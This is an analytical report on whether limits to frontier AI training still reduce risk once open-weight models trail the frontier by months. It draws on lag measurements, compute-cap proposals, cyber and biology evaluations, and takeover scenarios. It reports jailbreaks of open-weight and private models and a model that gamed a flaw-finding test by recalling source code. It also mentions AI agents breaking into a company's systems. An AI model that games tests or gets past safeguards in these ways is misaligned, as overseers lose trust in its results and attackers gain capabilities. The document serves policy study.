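# What limits on frontier AI training still achieve once near-frontier models are public

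## Open weights, the frontier and what a training limit restricts

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI in China release models this way, and OpenAI and Amazon in the United States have released some. Other developers, including Anthropic, keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet. The frontier consists of the most capable models at any given time, whether or not they have been released. So far, frontier models have been private, and the best open-weight models have been a few months behind.

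Some researchers want governments to agree not to let anyone build models more capable than today's best. These limits could take several forms, such as a cap on the computation used to train a model or a mandatory wait between models. They would apply only to future models and could not recall one that people around the world have already copied. What they can still achieve therefore depends on how capable the copied models are and on what exactly signatories agree to give up.

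### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Running the model to answer a question is called inference. A computer turns the question into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer to predict the next fragment of text, adds that fragment to the text, and repeats. Training is the earlier and far more laborious process that sets the weights. The developer feeds the model vast amounts of text and other data, measures how wrong its output is, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months.

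Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or switch the model off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that release ends these options permanently, because people can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. Refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests, often lasts only until someone with the weights trains it away. The institute's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals without any retraining, by asking again.

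Downloading a model is easier than running it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each fill 2.8 terabytes, the memory of about 35 Nvidia H100 chips. A medium-sized company could afford that, but a hobbyist could not. However, models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less, according to an August 2025 result in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings.

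Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is one reason it is cheaper to follow the frontier than to lead it. The follower learns from the stronger model's answers and avoids much of the cost of working out how to produce them. How much Chinese developers owe to distillation is disputed. The Trump administration has considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories over it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Several of China's leading laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

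The other is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less computation. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, GPT-4 scored about 126 on its release. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, scored 133 after a training run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's. Some of that reduction may be due to distillation, which Epoch's figures do not separate from algorithmic progress.

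### How far public models trail the frontier

The public lag is the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and first appearing in an open-weight model. To estimate it, researchers score many models on the same tests and find the date when private models were last at the level of the best open-weight model.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its analysts took the open-weight model with the highest index score and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time elapsed since that date. To test significance, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if it scored higher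 in at least 5% of the resamples. This is a lenient test, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, shows the difference. It scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so on central estimates K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the confidence interval around K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, so the 5% rule can also match it with newer private models.

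A separate Epoch estimate, from September 2026, has the top score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a four-month lag is a little under 5 points. But when Epoch directly measured the distance between the best model and the best open-weight model on the same day, the average was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. The generous matching rule probably explains most of the discrepancy, since six months at the same pace comes to 7 points. Eight points is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So an open-weight model might plausibly be as good as a given frontier model after four months, but six or seven months is a safer figure for one that is as good on the best estimate.

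AISI measured only cyber skills and used a different method. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, and compared success rates. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks. In one of these tests, a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. These two results give the published lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

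The longer figure rests on fewer tests, and the networks had no active defenders. The institute also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. But its comparison includes private models only up to February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had seen, and the comparison doesn't show how soon public models will match them.

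In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete, working cyber exploits by itself, about five months after Anthropic had announced the same ability in Mythos Preview. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the private frontier on Epoch's cyber index. The two findings can both be true, because a model can gain an ability well before it matches the skill of the first model to have it. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which is a reason to give Barry's independent figure more weight.

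The newest general measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is dated 3 December 2026. It counts the days between each open-weight release and the first day a publicly available private model had scored as high, using an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that is meant for comparisons over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared in the meantime. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap did not shrink steadily across earlier releases. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

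A forecast from June happens to illustrate the same point. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend line of another Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would close around 3 December 2026, the day of Raschka's measurement. Dborin did not believe this projection. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months.

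### Kimi K3 and the trouble with parity

Kimi K3 brought the subject to Washington. Moonshot presented the model on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights on 27 July. Arena, a service where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, found that developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which covers the part of a website that users see. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and outranked the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier weeks before. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported these results but warned that early benchmarks may overstate how reliably a model does real work. In Moonshot's own tests, The Decoder reported, K3 ranked behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of everything else.

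The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then tested K3 together on harder tasks. One test used 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measured how far a model got in turning each into a working attack. K3 did better than any previous open-weight model but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. A model can thus match the frontier on one test and fall well short on another in the same summer.

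Benchmark parity probably makes public models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring all models on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once the strongest models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer show how far apart they are.

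An open model can also be only a few months behind the frontier and still score far below it. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. By late November, after a revision that added tests on which Chinese models do worse, Claude Fable 5.2 was at 65 on the same index and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware. Raschka's 93-day lag is for the same K3.1 Pro in almost the same week.

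The largest omission from the figures above is models that companies have finished but that nobody outside can test. Every figure measures the lag from when a private model becomes available to customers or testers, so public models' true lag behind the frontier is longer by however long companies hold their models back.

The lag can also change. Tom's Hardware reports estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, now that the United States has tightened its rules on renting out advanced chips and American developers have made their models harder to distil. Axios reported that, in the argument that followed K3, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a ban on open weights and called for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models. The chip controls and the crackdown on distillation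 would lengthen the lag without limiting what American companies may train.

### What a signatory gives up

A country that signs a training restraint can still use every model already published. It loses only the advantage that the models it would have built would have had over those it can download. For a country whose developers trail the public models, that loss is very small at first, because it can download better models than it can make. Most of the loss falls on the few countries and companies at the frontier.

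The simplest form of restraint is a cap on computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, proposed one in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They aim to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades, until people can build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

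Large runs need thousands of specialised chips, so the coalition would enforce the cap by controlling them. Members would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect their use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s working at half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an unmonitored set would pass 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. The agreement also restricts research, since better algorithms would otherwise let a permitted run produce ever stronger models.

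Running existing models stays legal, including several trained with more compute than the cap allows. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight. Epoch estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, and, more speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for the private GPT-5, or 66 times the cap. A signatory could keep using DeepSeek-R1 indefinitely but could not train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues defend the low cap by arguing that nobody knows at what scale the danger begins and that a cap set too high could do enormous damage. The parties could change the cap later.

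The height of the cap also determines which developers it restricts. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop everyone's larger runs at once, and the leaders' existing private models would stay ahead of public ones, at least until permitted runs improve. A cap just above the largest run to date would bind only the leaders. Everyone behind them could keep training until they caught up with today's frontier, and public models' lag would shrink toward zero.

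A capability threshold limits what a model can do, regardless of what it took to train. Developers would test a model as they built it and stop if it could, say, break into a well-defended network unaided. This restricts a signatory less than a cap does, because it may train at any scale as long as the model stays under the threshold. But it is harder to predict what the limit will cost, because a developer can only test a model after spending a good part of the money on it, whereas an inspector can count chips before training starts. The threshold also has to be above what public models can already do. Otherwise signatories give up building a capability that anyone, including a country that never signed, can download. Someone also has to choose the test, and the choice matters. A threshold based on Arena's rankings, for example, would have treated K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol as equals.

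Under a required wait, a developer that has finished one model must let a set period pass before it trains a more capable one or, in some proposals now under discussion in the United States, before it does certain things with the model it has. The wait delays a signatory's progress without permanently limiting its capabilities. The signatory may lose its lead, however, in roughly the time by which public models lag the frontier. Suppose the leaders must wait six months, public models are four months behind, and the developers of open-weight models have not signed. After about four months, the public models reach the level at which the leaders stopped, and others pass the leaders during the last two months of the wait. Followers that depend on distillation would move more slowly because they would have no newer model to copy. If everyone waits, the order stays the same and each advance comes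 six months later.

Scher and colleagues make a similar estimate for a halt. They think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

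## Four things that make an AI risk larger

A common objection to training restraint is that it comes too late. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece from an American news outlet, is a clear example. Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Google DeepMind's chief executive, had called for an AI treaty with China and warned that nobody can stop a person who has an open-weight hacking system from using it. Free Beacon replied that Chinese hackers had already used that kind of program against Taiwanese government websites, so the people calling for a pause were "already too late". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

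1. Models with dangerous capabilities are already public.
2. Nobody can recall them.
3. Therefore, a limit on training new models removes no danger.

The claim about recall is sound, and *Beyond the Binary* (Centre for Future Generations, 2026) makes it too. Governments could still control who runs the largest models by limiting chips, since Kimi K3 needs more than Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let anyone keep outside a monitored site. That limit would not cover smaller models.

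Whether dangerous capability is already public depends on the kind of danger. A week after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, a Semafor column, *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, concluded that China's open models did not yet seem able to do much damage. By late September, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build working exploits by itself, so dangerous hacking capability is at least becoming public. Free Beacon gives no example from biology or any other field.

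Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs a further assumption, which Free Beacon doesn't defend: that every AI risk depends only on capabilities that are already public. A training limit can't affect those capabilities, but it can prevent new models, and whether that removes any danger depends on what those models would have done. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, describes commentators who go further and want American companies to drop the filters on their own models because the "genie is out of the bottle". That follows only if the next models are no more dangerous than those already public.

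People who raise this objection often raise a different one too. In TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, John Strand, who owns a security company, says that slowing down only works if each side believes the other will slow down too. Free Beacon makes a similar point about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, noting that four more countries have acquired the bomb since it took effect. Someone can share these doubts about whether a restraint would hold and still think that one that did hold would prevent a great deal of harm.

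### The four drivers

Four things can make an AI risk larger, and a training restraint affects each of them differently.

An AI risk is larger when many people can reach a higher level of capability. This level includes everything open-weight models can do and whatever users can get out of private models despite their safeguards. It only goes up, because nobody can recall published weights.

An AI risk is also larger when the leader is further ahead of everyone else. The leader is usually a company or a government, but it could be an AI system that has escaped its developers' control. Anyone with the hardware can download and run the best open-weight model, so the leader's advantage over everyone else is at most its advantage over that model.

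A long lead can be dangerous, but it can also leave room for caution. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of authoritarian states. Qian complains that nobody in Washington could tell her how far ahead is far enough.

The amount of AI in use depends on how many copies are running and how much work and how many decisions people hand over to them. It can grow without any new model. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that businesses could keep finding new uses for today's models even if companies stopped building more powerful ones tomorrow.

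The last is haste, when developers train or release models with less care than they would take without competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

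According to Rodriguez, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Release counts are weaker evidence of haste, because they show a fast pace but not that anyone skipped a test. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* reports that ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, and that the big American laboratories launched or updated at least 10 to 12.

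### Holding the frontier still

The effect of a training restraint on a particular risk is the difference in that risk between two scenarios. In the first, today's best model stays the best, but weaker models keep spreading. Developers of open-weight models catch up with the best model, businesses adopt it and criminals learn to use what they can download. In the second, the frontier keeps advancing at its present pace.

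By Epoch's figures, the frontier advances roughly 14 index points a year and public models are roughly 8 points behind it. Suppose the frontier is either held at its current level or allowed to keep advancing, and public models improve at the same pace in both cases until they reach the held level. They get there after about seven months, and until then the public has the same capabilities either way. After a year, the best model is 14 points better if the frontier kept advancing, but the best public model is only 6 points better. After two years, the differences are 28 and 20 points. Restraint therefore affects risks from frontier models first, and risks from models people can download only later.

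A real agreement would limit AI progress less completely than this. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects models to keep improving under a cap on computation because data and algorithms would improve. A country that had not signed could also overtake the held model, though perhaps not quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American companies.

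The right comparison for a restraint is what would happen without it, not zero risk, because existing models would stay in use and harmful incidents would continue. Finke cites the AI Risk Repository, a public database, which counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A count of 400 in the first year of a restraint would not show that it had failed, because there might have been more without it. Amodei makes the same point about safety in general when he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero, but the right choices can make them very small.

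The test also leaves out how people use the time a pause gives them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists capability restraint, progress on safety techniques and the ability to evaluate risk as things that safe development needs. If a pause gives researchers time to improve the last two, it is worth more than this comparison shows.

### Five cases

The risk of an engineered pandemic depends mostly on how capable widely available AI is. Very few people want to start a pandemic, so the risk grows as more of them get better help. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei worries that capable models could help attackers quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defending against them would take years.

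Whether a limit on frontier training helps depends on which models already have the dangerous ability. If public models have it, the limit comes too late to keep it from anyone. If only the best private models have it, public models will probably gain it within months, with or without the limit. If no model has it, the limit keeps it from everyone for as long as the limit holds.

Scott Alexander is less worried, and argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that there will be a warning. The median number of deaths in non-state bioterrorist incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects governments to panic and ban everything after the first small attack. But a ban at that point could not recall the weights already published. Alexander also concedes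 that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Slower progress at the frontier would lengthen that interval, making a warning more likely.

The risk of a mass cyberattack grows with the AI capability available to many people and the amount of AI in use. An attacker with a good enough model can run many copies against many targets, so attacks can become more numerous without becoming more sophisticated. This case best supports Free Beacon's argument. Even if frontier models stopped advancing, public models would catch up with today's best hackers, and criminals would run more of them. A training limit would prevent only hacking skill beyond that level, and would keep it from defenders as well as attackers. Signatories would keep their existing models, so the limit would not require leaders to give up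 advanced cybersecurity tools while under attack, which Free Beacon says no sane leader would do.

The risk that one company or state seizes power depends mainly on its lead over rivals. That lead shrinks if the frontier stops for everyone, but can last or widen if the frontier keeps advancing. The spread of open weights strengthens the case for restraint here, because a rival can download much of what it needs to close the gap.

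All this assumes that every leader stops. If only American companies stopped, a rival state could pass them with a model it trained in secret, which is the outcome Amodei fears most. A government could also repress its own people without a lead over other countries, by using existing models on a large enough scale. The amount of AI in use is therefore a second driver of risk, and halting frontier training barely affects it.

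Mass job loss depends mostly on how much AI is in use. Rodriguez thinks that today's models alone could transform the economy and that businesses have barely begun to use them. If so, many of the losses would come with or without limits on training. But capability matters too, because companies can replace more kinds of work with a more capable model. Keeping the frontier where it is would protect the jobs that today's models cannot do. Finke includes rising unemployment among the risks that signatories might want to reduce, but a training cap is a poor tool for that. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a ban on building more AI computing power in the United States, which would suit that goal better because it would restrict running models as well as training them.

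The last case is a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, that is more capable than the people and tools overseeing it. Alexander thinks open-weight models pose only a limited threat of takeover, because private models about six months ahead of them could warn people and help them prepare, provided the private models were aligned. If the misaligned model is itself at the frontier, there is no stronger model to do this. Haste also increases the risk, because a developer in a hurry has less time to notice that something is wrong.

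If no one has yet built a model that people can't check, holding the frontier where it is makes it much less likely that anyone will. Even then, more copies of existing models will still misbehave. A model's lead over others is an imperfect measure of whether people can check it, though. Two rival companies could have equally capable, equally misaligned models that their overseers can't check, even though neither is ahead.

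### Older ways of sorting the risks

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, most analysts divided AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structure, which covers how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology. One of their examples is the railways of 1914. By one account, the railways' interlocking timetables helped cause the First World War by forcing governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

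The three categories differ in whose behaviour would have to change. Changing the behaviour of one malicious user can prevent misuse, and changing that of one careless engineer can prevent an accident, but a structural risk stays about the same whichever individual you change. The categories are useful for deciding whom to regulate, but they don't tell you whether a training limit would help. A terrorist who uses AI to engineer a virus and a president who uses it to seize power are both misusing it, but spreading capability makes the terrorist more dangerous and gives the president's opponents a better chance of resisting. Job loss and haste are both structural, but holding the frontier still would do little about job loss, while it could remove the main reason to hurry.

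The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligence between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

Anthropic's July statement divides the risks by who holds the AI. Amodei is most concerned that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. He doesn't think it matters whether such models have open weights. His second concern is that powerful models may help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, or may have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may make these risks worse.

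The primary concern is only about an authoritarian lead. Someone who fears that an American company could seize power would also count that company's lead. The July letter that Amodei was answering was signed by 235 companies, which argued that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*). They were more concerned about breaches and malfunctions than coups, and they also had an obvious commercial interest in open models.

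The secondary concern groups misuse with misalignment because testing before release could catch both. A training limit does little about misuse of models that are already public, but much more about a misaligned system that nobody has built yet. Neither concern covers job loss or haste, which Amodei added in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He listed serious economic disruption among the risks and wrote that a commercial race to the bottom can make all of them more acute.

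## Misuse by many people with public models

Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China) announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards. It then, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass them on.

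During those two weeks, Zhipu could still choose who used GLM-5.3. After that, neither Zhipu nor any government could, even with an agreement to limit training.

Blocking model-sharing sites does not help much. China bans Hugging Face, the main Western site for downloading models, yet Chinese companies' models still make up 41% of downloads from the site, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write in The Wire China. Licences are weak too. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes, according to *Beyond the Binary*.

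Chip controls would not detect people running GLM-5.3 either. It has 320 billion weights, so five or six H100s could probably run it, well under the 16 that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would leave unmonitored.

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their normal protections. Other private models did worse than Claude. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of general ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But xAI and Google can repair their models for every user at once, while Zhipu can't do that for GLM-5.3 because its weights are public.

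### What evaluators found

In mid-2026 the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, Zhipu's previous model, on tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, The Next Web reported, and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more mixed result. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose. It kept refusing when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks. But it never refused any of ten technical tasks that involved building an exploit. The results probably differ because the tasks were worded differently. GLM-5.2 seems to react to openly malicious requests,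 not to the work itself.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it provides little evidence of how much they would help anyone.

For a public model, refusals matter less than ability, because users can remove the refusals. CAISI measured hacking ability with ExploitBench, a Chrome test that scores each model by the share of steps towards a full attack it completes. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in June 2026, and Kimi K3 scored 32% in CAISI's later test. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%.

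GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's count of complete, working exploits on the same test. GLM-5.3 built an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, which GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had never done.

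The security company Irregular independently tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The model moved between machines, wrote its own tools and repaired them when they broke. The first private model Irregular had seen do this was GPT-5.2, in December 2025.

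In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which gave it an unfair clue or confirmed what it had already found. Scores for finding flaws in well-known code may therefore overstate how well the model would find them in unfamiliar code. Tests of private models have the same problem.

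Public models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its 32-step simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make more than 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

There are far fewer documented cases of actual harm than these results might suggest. Free Beacon's example of Chinese hackers and Taiwanese government websites is one of the few specific ones. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* noted that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. In the best-known AI break-in of 2026, OpenAI's own agents, running on private models, got into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

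The list of known cases may be short partly because nobody can see the misuse. When an attacker runs a downloaded model, no company has logs of it, and the victim may learn that someone broke in without learning which model they used. GLM-5.3 had also been public for only two months when Irregular's results came out. So the short list is weak evidence that public models are safe, but it counts against claims that they have already caused a disaster.

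### A biology trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on biological misuse comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use the internet but not AI, and 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

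The tasks modelled reverse genetics, or building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

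The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes the possibilities that AI has no effect and that it lowers the chance of success. Their estimate for the three core tasks combined was similar, at 1.32.

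The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The study also does not show what a more determined person could do. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. On the other hand, the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to find, and participants did not have to combine the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

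AI helps novices much more in tests on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The exception was a long written virology task, on which the groups scored about the same. Together, the studies suggest that AI already gives novices much better answers, but that answers are only part of laboratory work. Later models may help more with the rest, for example by watching what a person does and correcting it.

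CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out four months after the trial ended. CAISI did not test how well models coach someone in a laboratory, but people can probably now get whatever help the trial's 2025 models gave from a model they have downloaded. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of 2026 models, public or private, and the 1.4 figure does not measure how much more help they give.

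### Marginal risk

These results show what public models can do, but not how much danger they add. Marginal risk is the extra harm people could do with a model beyond what they could already do with existing tools, including search engines, textbooks and other AI models. A model that explains something found on the first page of a web search adds no marginal risk, even if the explanation looks alarming.

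OpenAI used this kind of reasoning in 2025 before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, describe how the company tried to make the model as good as possible at malicious tasks under controlled conditions and concluded that it was no more dangerous than other existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

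Petropoulos and colleagues object that the baseline for the comparison keeps changing, because each new model becomes part of it. A long series of releases can therefore add a lot of danger even if every one passes the test. If each release made an attacker 10% more effective than the last, none would look serious by itself, but after ten the attacker would be about 2.6 times as effective. A limit on training would stop the whole series, which testing one model at a time might never do.

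GLM-5.3 is a good example from cybersecurity. Before August 2026, an ordinary criminal could download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, or try to misuse a private model that had safeguards and company monitoring. Mythos Preview could build complete exploits, but Anthropic had given it only to selected defenders. GLM-5.3 added a good deal of risk because it offered anyone an ability that had been hard to get. An equally skilled model published in November might have been cheaper to run, but it would have added much less risk because criminals would already have had GLM-5.3. Stopping the development of such a model in November would therefore have prevented little misuse.

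In biology, the trial measures marginal risk because both groups had the internet. Its results suggest that the mid-2025 models helped novices modestly at most. At the top of the interval for the three core tasks, about 15 in 100 novices would have finished instead of six or seven. Even that increase could matter if many people tried, but few would, and the trial's tasks cover only part of what they would have to do. A much more capable model might help far more, particularly if it could make up for a novice's lack of practical skill. That possibility is the strongest biological argument for a training limit, and no experiment has yet tested it.

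### Misuse that a training limit could still prevent

A training agreement cannot prevent misuse that public models already make possible, but it could still prevent misuse that needs a more capable model than any now public.

| Misuse | Evidence so far | Could a training limit still prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for known browser flaws | GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test | No |
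| Getting answers to sensitive biology questions | GLM-5.2 answered more of them than American models did | No |
| Breaking into simulated networks in many steps | GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios | Only the harder attacks |
| Hacking at the level of the newest private models | GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index | Only if it also binds developers of open-weight models |
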